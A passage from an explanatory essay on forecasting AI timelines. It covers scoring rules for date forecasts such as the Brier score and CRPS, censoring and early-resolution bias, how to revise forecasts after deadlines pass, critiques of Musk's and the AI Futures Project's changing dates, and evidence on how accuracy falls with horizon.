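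Anna gives the event a 96% chance of coming within fifteen years and Ben gives it 14%, so both would start today, although their median dates are more than sixty years apart. Even a forecaster with a median date 95 years away would start today, if that forecaster also thought the yearly chance was constant. Further argument between Anna and Ben about the date wouldn't change what the government should do this year.

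Their agreement is fragile. If the program took five years to build, Ben's probability would drop to 5% and he would wait. He would also wait if lateness were only three times as bad as earliness, because the threshold would rise to 25%. Carol, who thinks the event will never happen, would not start. So everyone agrees to start only if lateness is much worse than earliness, preparation is slow, and everyone sees at least a modest chance that the event will come before the work is done. Preparation also has to stay slow even once the danger is obvious. If a government could then finish the job in five years, five years is the figure to use, provided the warning comes in time.

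Early preparation must also stay useful, and with AI it may not. Within a few years, METR's set of tasks became unreliable for measuring the most capable models, and a safety test or training course designed around today's systems could become outdated just as fast. A program that has to be rebuilt every few years is more like the one David and Emma disagreed about.

Acting too early can also be the more harmful mistake. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists. A country that did so too soon would be short of them for years. Steps that can't be reversed also call for more care. Chow and colleagues cite work by Acemoglu and Lensman, which found that if society can't undo its adoption of a technology that might cause a disaster, it should adopt it gradually and wait to see what happens.

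Even when all these conditions hold, a government may not be able to afford everything that passes the test. If it faces ten slow-moving dangers and has money for three programs, it has to decide which to start first, and for that it needs to know which dangers are likely to arrive soonest.

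## How is a forecast of "when" scored?

A government that can afford only three programs will want to know which of its advisers predict dates well. Suppose it asks two of them, Frank and Grace, at the start of 2026 how likely an event is to happen by the end of each year from 2026 to 2030. The event happens in 2028. The table gives their Brier score for each deadline, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

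| Deadline (end of year) | Has it happened? | Frank's probability | Frank's Brier score | Grace's probability | Grace's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 2027 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2028 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2029 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2030 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Total | | | 0.31 | | 1.01 |

If the government had asked only about 2030, Grace would have won, with a score of 0.0004 to Frank's 0.01. She would also have won on 2028 or 2029 alone. But she thought the event would probably happen by the end of 2026, and anyone who believed her would have been ready about two years too soon. Frank wins easily over all five deadlines because Grace's three wins are small and her two losses are large.

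Scoring a forecast on one deadline is misleading because it ignores how the forecaster spread the probability before that date. A forecaster who was certain that the event would happen in the first week of 2026 would get a perfect score on the 2030 deadline, and one who was certain that it would never happen would get a perfect score on the 2027 deadline. Over all five deadlines, they would score 2 and 3 respectively, much worse than Frank or Grace. An organizer who waits until after the event to choose a single deadline can often choose which forecaster wins.

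### Scoring the whole curve

There is nothing special about the last day of a year, so a fairer test would use every possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this by adding up the Brier score over all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's by-date probability for the date *t*, and *T* is the date on which the event happens. The term 1{*t* ≥ *T*} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so its graph is a single step. The CRPS measures how far the forecaster's curve is from that step. At dates before the event, forecasters lose points for the probability they have already assigned, and at later dates for the probability they have not yet assigned.

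The squared gap has no units and *dt* is a length of time, so the CRPS is measured in time. The table uses one-year intervals, so its totals are rough CRPS values of 0.31 years (just under four months) for Frank and 1.01 years for Grace. If the government had asked about every half-year, there would be twice as many Brier scores, but each would count for half as much.

If a forecaster names a single date with complete confidence, the CRPS is the error in years. The forecaster's curve jumps from 0 to 1 on the named date. The gap is 1 between that date and the real one and 0 everywhere else, so the total is the time between the two dates. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this allows a direct comparison between people who give one date and people who give probabilities.

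If Herbert Simon had named November 1967 as the date of the first computer chess champion, his CRPS would have been 29.5 years. Someone who admitted in 1957 to having no idea and spread the probability evenly over the next fifty years would have scored about 8.4 years. That even spread could not have scored better than 4.2 years, whenever the event happened, but someone who named the correct date, May 1997, would have scored zero. A forecast that admits uncertainty can therefore score better than one that is confident and badly wrong, but the best scores go to forecasts that are both confident and right.

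The CRPS counts an error about 2027 as heavily as an error about 2047, which won't suit everyone. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, describe a version that gives each date a weight chosen in advance. They also recommend plotting the average Brier score against the deadline, because which forecaster is better can depend on the deadline a user cares about. In their simulated contest to predict when products would fail, one forecaster had good information but predicted dates that were too late, and another had less information but used it perfectly. The first did better for deadlines up to about six and a half months, and the second did better beyond seven months.

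### Proper scores and near misses

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something they don't believe. It is *strictly* proper if they should always expect a worse one. The Brier score passes the stricter test. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Since the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, forecasters should also state the whole curve honestly.

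Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who gives the true chance of about 17% will average 0.72, while one who says 5% will average 0.80.

Taking the logarithm of that probability makes the rule proper. The logarithmic score is this logarithm with a minus sign added, so lower is better. For a forecast of a date, it uses the probability density on the day the event happened. Using whole years instead of days, Frank gave 2028 a probability of 30% (60% minus 30%) and Grace gave it 10%. Their scores are 1.20 and 2.30, so Frank again scores better.

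The two rules can disagree because the logarithmic score ignores near misses. Suppose two more advisers each give 2028 a 10% chance. One splits the rest equally between 2027 and 2029, and the other puts it all on 2040. They get the same logarithmic score, but their CRPS values are about 0.4 years and 9.7 years. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo, who argued that only the probability near the true value should count when we judge a scientist's conclusions, but note that atmospheric scientists have disagreed. The CRPS seems better for planning, because preparations made for 2027 or 2029 would probably be of some use in 2028, while preparations made for 2040 might not.

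The logarithmic score is better at discouraging false certainty. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Metaculus, which bases its scores on this rule, warns that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. On the Brier score, the same move increases the penalty for being wrong by less than 0.02. To prevent infinite penalties, Metaculus adds a small, evenly spread amount of probability to every forecast of a date.

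### Events that have not happened yet

Many forecasts about AI concern events that haven't happened. Statisticians call the date of such an event *censored*, which means we know only that it is later than today. Part of the forecast can still be scored. At the end of 2027, the first two rows of the table are final, and Frank has 0.10 and Grace has 1.00. Their probabilities for 2028 to 2030 can't be scored yet. Judging those sooner requires indirect evidence, such as a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast predicted.

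The general method is to choose a cut-off date in advance and stop the CRPS there. Taggart and colleagues show that the shortened score is still proper for the part of the curve before the cut-off. The logarithmic score has a similar version, which uses the probability the forecaster gave to the event not happening by the cut-off if it hasn't happened by then. With a cut-off at the end of 2027 and no event by that date, Frank would score 0.36 for his 70% and Grace would score 1.61 for her 20%.

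A cut-off also keeps the CRPS finite when an event may never happen. If a forecaster's curve levels off at 95% and the event then happens, the missing 5% adds 0.0025 to the score every year forever, so the total is infinite without a cut-off. With one, the forecaster can give an honest probability to "never".

Scoring only the events that have already happened favors forecasters who predict everything too early. Taggart and colleagues showed this with their 10,000 simulated products, about 21% of which had failed after four months. One forecaster knew the true odds, and another had the same information but expected the last stage before failure to take half as long as it really did. On the failed products alone, the second forecaster had the better average CRPS, 0.24 months against 0.32. When they scored all 10,000 products with a cut-off at six months, the forecaster who knew the true odds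 did better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

Some summaries of a curve can't be scored fairly with a cut-off. Suppose two forecasters agree on every date up to the end of 2030, by which time both give the event a 90% chance. One puts the remaining 10% in 2031 and the other in 2131. Their median dates are identical, but their mean dates are ten years apart, and nothing that happens by 2030 can show which mean was better. Taggart and colleagues prove that medians and other percentiles can be scored soundly with a cut-off, but means can't. This is a good reason to ask AI forecasters for a median date instead of a mean, or "expected", date.

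Sometimes observation stops at an unplanned moment, as when patients drop out of a medical trial. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) cut off the forecast in the same way as the data, then apply an ordinary proper score. If nobody knows when observation would have stopped, they average over the possible dates. Their method assumes that, given what the forecaster already knew, the time when observation ends provides no information about when the event would have happened. This assumption can easily fail for AI measurements. If METR stopped publishing time horizons because models had become too capable for its tasks, the end of the data would be a sign that the 160-hour mark was close.

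### Too many early yeses

A question with a deadline can resolve as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only when the deadline passes. Suppose forecasters answer 1,000 questions at the start of 2026, each asking whether something will happen by the end of 2030. They give every event a 20% chance, and 200 of the events do happen, 40 each year. At the end of 2026, 40 questions have resolved, all as "yes". Someone who looked only at resolved questions would find that events given a 20% chance had happened 100% of the time. The same would be true at the end of 2029, with 160 questions resolved. The rate would drop to 20% only at the end of 2030, when the 800 questions about events that didn't happen resolve as "no".

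Real question sets have mixed deadlines, which makes the error smaller and harder to notice. Suppose there are another 1,000 questions, also forecast at 20%, with a deadline at the end of 2026. By then, 200 of those have resolved yes and 800 no. Adding the 40 early yeses gives 240 out of 1,040, or 23%, so the forecasters look slightly too cautious even though they were perfectly calibrated.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this bias in real data. He collected all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines after that date, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future,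 even if the answer is already known, avoids the bias. Metaculus corrects for it in its public record.

Leaving questions out may mean a long wait. The US Geological Survey published thirty-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, so under this rule nobody can check them until 2038. Lehmann suggests collecting a probability for each year instead, so that reviewers can compare the forecast with events up to any date. An interim tally can also be biased toward no, because questions such as "Will this company still exist in 2030?" can resolve early only as no.

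A list of milestones that people expected by 2030 and that AI has already reached will make the forecasters look too cautious, whether or not they were. The same bias affects tests of AI models as forecasters, which often use old questions with known answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to meeting a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. They found that answers could be inferred this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

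### Credit for being right earlier

In a tournament, people can revise their forecasts every day, and the organizers want to reward those who foresee an event earliest. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens on the last one. One person says 75% from day 1 and another from day 91. If the organizers average each person's daily Brier scores over the days on which that person had a forecast, both get 0.0625. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, object that the first person's forecast was harder to make and more useful.

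The usual method is to average a forecaster's daily scores over the whole time the question is open. On Metaculus, where a positive score is better than chance, days before a person's first forecast count as zero. In the site's example, a five-day question resolves as yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then gives 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open, as Schuler and colleagues describe it, compared each person's daily Brier score with that day's median and divided the total by the number of days the question was open.

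That rule also penalizes a bad forecast more if someone makes it earlier. Schuler and colleagues think this is backwards, because early errors are more excusable when people know less. They propose giving more weight to errors made close to the outcome, and scoring every day without a forecast as completely wrong. But a bad forecast can mislead people for as long as it stands, so the existing rule is defensible.

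Averaging creates a worse problem when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question can stay open for 100 days and the event has a 0.2% chance of happening each day. The honest forecast on day 1 is 18%. If the event happens on day 2, the day-1 forecast makes up half of the forecaster's average score, but only a hundredth if the event never happens. An accurate day-1 forecast therefore improves the average far more when the event happens early than when it never happens, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying about 55% on day 1. Schuler and colleagues' proposal would have the same flaw on such questions, because its weights also depend on how long the question stays open.

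Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the days after an early resolution as zero. This gives each day a weight that doesn't depend on the outcome, though forecasters sometimes complain that they got a small score for being right. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the rule Good Judgment Open then used was not proper, and that forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by stating a much higher probability than they believed.

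Even a proper rule may fail to reward honest forecasts if forecasters are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that people usually receive their points when the event happens, so a forecaster who prefers rewards sooner will care more about the early outcomes. For example, an event that is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years has a 50% chance of happening in the first five. By their formula, a forecaster who discounts the future by 10% a year would expect the best discounted CRPS by claiming that chance is 62%.

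To test this, Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of Metaculus question, using only those whose deadlines had passed. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, those with a scheduled answer, such as an election result, happened 23.2% of the time, while those that could happen on any day before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time. The difference remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster only with themselves. Unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time had received an average forecast of 79%.

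The overestimate looks real, but impatience probably doesn't fully explain it. For impatience alone to raise forecasts from 70% to 79%, forecasters would have to value points won when the event happens about 60% more than points won at the deadline, even though most of these forecasts covered less than a year. People may overrate the chance of dramatic events. That would also explain why forecasts were too low when the question asked whether something would *not* happen, which is Hoga and Lehmann's reason for doubting that a mental bias is responsible.

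Whatever the cause, this error runs in the opposite direction to the early-resolution bias, so forecasters who overstate their probabilities can look well calibrated in a tally with too many early yeses. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and give no reward until then. They admit this works poorly for distant dates, because few people will make much effort now for points they will receive in twenty years.

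Researchers who want to measure skill, and don't need to pay anyone, can adjust for timing afterwards. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. On questions open for at least twelve weeks, average accuracy improved steadily as the answer approached, so people who forecast late had an easier task. Himmelstein and colleagues borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. In its standard form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

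1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. They adapted this to probability forecasts and allowed for the time left until the answer. A good forecast on a hard question three months ahead then counts as stronger evidence of skill than the same forecast made the day before.

Himmelstein and colleagues found that such estimates measured skill better than the simpler averages used in many earlier studies. But the model estimates each question's difficulty from people's answers, so it needs many people and many questions with known answers. Long-range AI forecasting rarely provides enough of either.

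## What should a forecaster say when the date passes and nothing has happened?

When a deadline passes without the event, the forecast is finished, and nothing the forecaster says afterwards can change its score. People will still want to know when the event is coming, so the forecaster needs a second forecast. An honest revision leaves the old forecast on the record and explains how the new date follows from it or from evidence that has arrived since. A forecaster who moves the deadline instead replaces the old date with the new one, as if there had been only one forecast and it were still open.

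Even a perfectly consistent forecaster often has to move a date back when nothing has happened, so a later date doesn't prove bad faith. How far it should move depends on how likely the forecaster thought the event was in the years that have just passed.

### Eight drawers

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave students a puzzle about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put the letter in one of your desk's eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. You open the drawers one at a time and have found nothing so far. What is the chance now that the letter is in the desk, and that it is in the next drawer?

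| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes the desk a worse bet and the next drawer a better one. To see why, imagine the missing 20% as two extra drawers that are locked, so that the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten. After four empty drawers, six are left, and four of those are unlocked. The chance that the letter is in an unlocked drawer is therefore 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next one is 1/6. In general, if the desk has *n* drawers and starts with a chance *L*₀ of holding the letter, then after *i* empty drawers

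chance for the desk = *L*₀(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*₀)

chance for the next drawer = *L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. People find them very hard to estimate. None of the 61 students in the main experiment gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In two-thirds of the answers, students held one of the chances constant, such as an 80% probability for the desk.

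The puzzle became much easier when Falk and colleagues added locked drawers, and 18 of 54 new students solved it. But none of the 54 could then solve the same problem when it was about a late-night bus. The bus had a 60% chance of still running and, if it was running, was equally likely to come in any five minutes between 11:30 and midnight. If it hasn't come by 11:55, the chance that it will come by midnight has fallen to 20%. This is discouraging for anyone who forecasts dates, because waiting for AI is much more like waiting for a bus than like searching a desk.

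Suppose Henry says at the start of 2027 that there is an 80% chance of AI doing a certain job by the end of 2034, with each of the eight years equally likely. If four years pass without the event, he should lower his probability that AI will meet the deadline to 67% and raise his probability for the coming year from 10% to 17%. A listener might well accuse him of contradicting himself. If the event still hasn't happened by the end of 2034, the remaining possibilities are that it happens later or never. Henry gave those a combined 20% but didn't say how he divided it between them. He would have a better answer if his original forecast had included probabilities for years after 2034.

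The chance of success in the next drawer rises only because fewer drawers remain. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one twice. For her, the chance that the desk is the right place and the chance that her next try succeeds both fall, to 70% and just under 9% after four failed searches. AI forecasters can't assume that each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, because nobody has a list of eight approaches to AGI of which one is likely to work.

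### Always 20 years away

Suppose Irene puts the hazard at a constant 3.4% a year, which makes her median date 20 years away. If nothing has happened a year later, her hazard is still 3.4% and her median date is still 20 years away. She can say "20 years" in 2027, 2047 and 2087 without contradicting herself, though people who joke that AI is always 20 years away assume that a forecaster like her must be cheating.

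Her probability for any fixed date does have to fall. In the simplest case, a constant hazard with a median of ten years, the event has a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2036. The chance that the first five years pass without it is the square root of one half, or 71%. If they do, the chance that it happens in the remaining five years is the same as it was for the first five, 29%. A forecaster who still says 50% at that point is making the same mistake as the student who stuck to 80%.

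Being consistent doesn't make Irene right. If her hazard were correct, the chance of 60 years passing without the event would be only one in eight. If Ben's hazard of 1% were correct, the chance would be 55%. After 60 years without the event, a reader who had trusted them equally should favor Ben by more than four to one.

Other forecasters expect the hazard to rise, perhaps because computers and methods keep improving. Still others don't know what the hazard is and try to estimate it from the years that pass without the event. The table compares three people who all start by giving the event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2036.

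| The forecaster's hazard | Chance of meeting the original date after 5 eventless years | Median date after 5 eventless years | Median date after 10 eventless years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, from under 1% in year 1 to 12% in year 10 | 41% | 6 years away | 4 years away |
| Constant at 6.7% | 29% | 10 years away | 10 years away |
| Unknown, and estimated from the failures | 25% | 15 years away | 20 years away |

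The forecaster with the rising hazard loses the least confidence, because that forecaster expected little to happen in the early years. But if this forecaster still says "ten years away" after five years, the passing of time can't be the reason. Something must have gone more slowly than expected, and the forecaster should be able to say what it was.

### How much to learn from failure

The third row of the table uses a method from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop founded the field of AI. Each year, this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work. He asked what this person should believe after hearing for 64 years that no one had built it.

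A classic answer is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a try, this gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought those odds were absurd for such an ambitious project, and that the excess optimism carried through to the later estimates.

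He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the yearly chance is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", controls how stubborn the forecaster is. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. A hundred failures lower the chance to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

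Davidson preferred a *v* of 1 and a starting chance of about 1 in 300 per year. On those figures, 64 years of failure reduced it only to 1 in 364, a drop of less than a fifth. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was weak evidence about the next 15 years, and that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% had to believe it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

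The method also shows how the expected date can move closer even as failures accumulate. Davidson counted "tries" in calendar years, but also by growth in research effort and in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Each failed try lowers the chance that the next will succeed, but when spending grows quickly, each year contains many more tries. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power.

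His overall estimate of 8% is now only of historical interest, because he deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were, and that evidence has since become overwhelming. The formula is still useful for working out how much to conclude from the mere fact that something hasn't happened yet.

### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster can check for bias before any deadline arrives. Today's probability that the event happens by a fixed date must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If it doesn't, the forecaster already has a reason to change today's probability.

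The forecaster with the constant hazard and the 50% chance by 2036 passes this test. There is a 29.3% chance that the event happens in the first five years, which would raise the probability to 100%. Otherwise, the probability falls to 29.3%. The average is 0.293 × 100% + 0.707 × 29.3%, or 50%. The forecaster knows that the probability is more likely to fall than rise, but the possible rise is enough larger than the fall to balance it.

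A forecaster's probability can also be more likely to rise than to fall. Suppose the event depends on a huge computing project that has a 75% chance of going ahead next year. With the project, the chance of the event by 2036 is 40%, and without it the chance is 8%. Today's probability should be 32%, and there is a 75% chance that the forecaster will raise it to 40% within a year. A run of changes in one direction is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster is biased, especially if it is one person's record on one question.

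The test does catch a common mistake. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of doing a certain job by 2030. They also think there is an even chance that one of next year's models will pass a particular hard exam, and that a pass would raise their 10% to 40%. Their probability should then already be at least 20%, since half of 40% is 20%. By the same reasoning, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will one day double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. People who are impressed by every new AI model, and could have predicted that they would be, have been setting their probabilities too low. The remedy is to change the number, by a lot if necessary, since staying close to an old estimate for the sake of consistency prolongs the mistake.

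The median date doesn't have to pass this test. Irene knows that her median will be a year later next year unless the event happens first, but she has no reason to move it today. (The mean date does have to average out, but that average includes cases in which the event comes early, which are no longer possible once the early years have passed.) So a median that slips by a year every year doesn't by itself show an error. To find one, a critic needs to know what probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by a fixed date, and how that probability changed.

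### Dates that cluster

Some data support the joke that AI is always 20 years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from the preceding decades. The most common predictions, from experts and non-experts alike, put it 15 to 25 years away.

Predicted dates from different decades were more alike, when counted in years from the day of the prediction, than one would expect if people were closing in on a particular year. Forecasters might choose a date at that distance because it is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that nobody will check, but many honest forecasters like Irene would produce the same cluster. We also can't conclude from the pattern that any one person kept moving a deadline, because the predictions came mostly from different people.

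Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They compared each predicted date with the end of the forecaster's expected lifetime. The dates didn't bunch up shortly before that point, as they should have if the claim were true. Some individuals may still have engaged in wishful thinking, but it doesn't explain the cluster.

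### Elon Musk's dates

Some of the best-known recent forecasts are for dates much less than 15 years ahead. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. In April 2024 he brought the date forward, guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he said "within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which would give him until April 2026.

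On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Free Press Journal, *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*, 2026). Three weeks later he broadened the prediction and loosened the deadline, saying that AI would surpass people in all areas by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028, according to a report on a Russian technology site (Jin, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, 2026).

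In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compares Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026. He says the earlier one didn't come true and accuses Musk of quietly pushing the date back by two years. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and says Musk never replied.

The accusation is partly fair. On most readings, Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 failed, though this is open to dispute because he never defined "smarter than any one human". But the newer forecast changes the event as well as the date, since it covers everything except physical work.

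Repeating "around the end of next year" after 29 months could be consistent. If Musk's first date was a median and his hazard was constant, there was a 38% chance that the event still wouldn't have happened by then. But the reasons he gave in 2024, AI hardware growing tenfold every nine months or faster and "many, many software breakthroughs", suggest a hazard that rises quickly. With a hazard that rose steadily from zero, his median by August 2026 should have been about seven months away instead of sixteen. He should have said whether the growth had disappointed him or he was now predicting something harder.

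One of Musk's longer-range forecasts slipped in the same way. In April 2024 he thought the total computing of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, or 2029. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humanity in about five years, or about 2031 (Népszava, *Elon Musk*, 2026; Ingham, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, 2026). These events aren't quite the same either, and he gave no probabilities that anyone could use to check whether the change was reasonable.

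### Revising in public

Forecasters can revise a forecast before its deadline. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% METR time horizon of eight hours by then. He reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the long-run figure of 210, but that the big jump hadn't come.

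Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had to revise in the other direction. In January 2026, the longest METR time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she declared her forecast much too conservative with ten months left. She also reported that the 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both writers had stated their earlier expectations in numbers, so readers could see how big the surprise was.

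The most detailed record of changing dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had, mainly because the group now assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

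Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and one headline in The Guardian said that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the coverage contained substantial errors. Some reports had compared an old most likely year with a new median date. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so switching from one to the other looks like a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. The group's most likely year had been 2027, but its medians were somewhat later from the start. The group admitted in the same post that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

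Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They gave four reasons for the change. METR had improved its measurements, new models had continued the fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

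The last reason deserves the most suspicion. Kokotajlo kept the same definition of the event but cut his estimate of what it would require to a third, based on an impression. At one doubling every four months, that cut shortens the forecast by about six months, or roughly a third of the total change. Readers can calculate this effect and dispute it only because he published the number.

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company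 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

That is a large change for three months, but it doesn't fail the drift test. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to that much acceleration by November. A surprise that rare can justify a large update without showing that the earlier forecast was biased. The group also wrote that its model had been wrong and listed possible explanations, though it couldn't settle on one.

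The new date relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, much of the reason for the revision would disappear. The group's simpler calculations, which didn't all use METR's figure in the same way, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development down substantially. This condition is sensible, since governments and companies are now discussing such a slowdown, but it needs its own resolution rule. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone will have to decide whether any slowdown that year was substantial and deliberate enough to cancel the forecast. It would be much better to agree on how to decide this before the year begins.

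## How quickly does accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

Readers need to know how much less to trust an AI forecast that looks thirty years ahead than one that looks one year ahead. Most studies find that accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, but the speed varies so much between subjects that no single rate describes it. The usual assumption is more specific, that accuracy falls steadily until, at some distance, a forecast is no better than a guess.

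The best-known evidence comes from Expert Political Judgment, a project in which Philip Tetlock asked political experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy looked up the scores behind this remark and found a smaller decline than it had expected. The table converts those scores into rough percentages.

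| Forecasters and horizon | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1 to 2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3 to 5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1 to 2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3 to 5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The experts' forecasts became slightly less accurate as the horizon lengthened, while those of the non-experts, who were highly educated people working outside their own fields, hardly changed. But the experts' accuracy was already low one or two years ahead, when they predicted only about a sixth of the variation in outcomes. Tetlock's results don't show what happens beyond five years, because only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when he published them in 2005.

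### Bombs and borders

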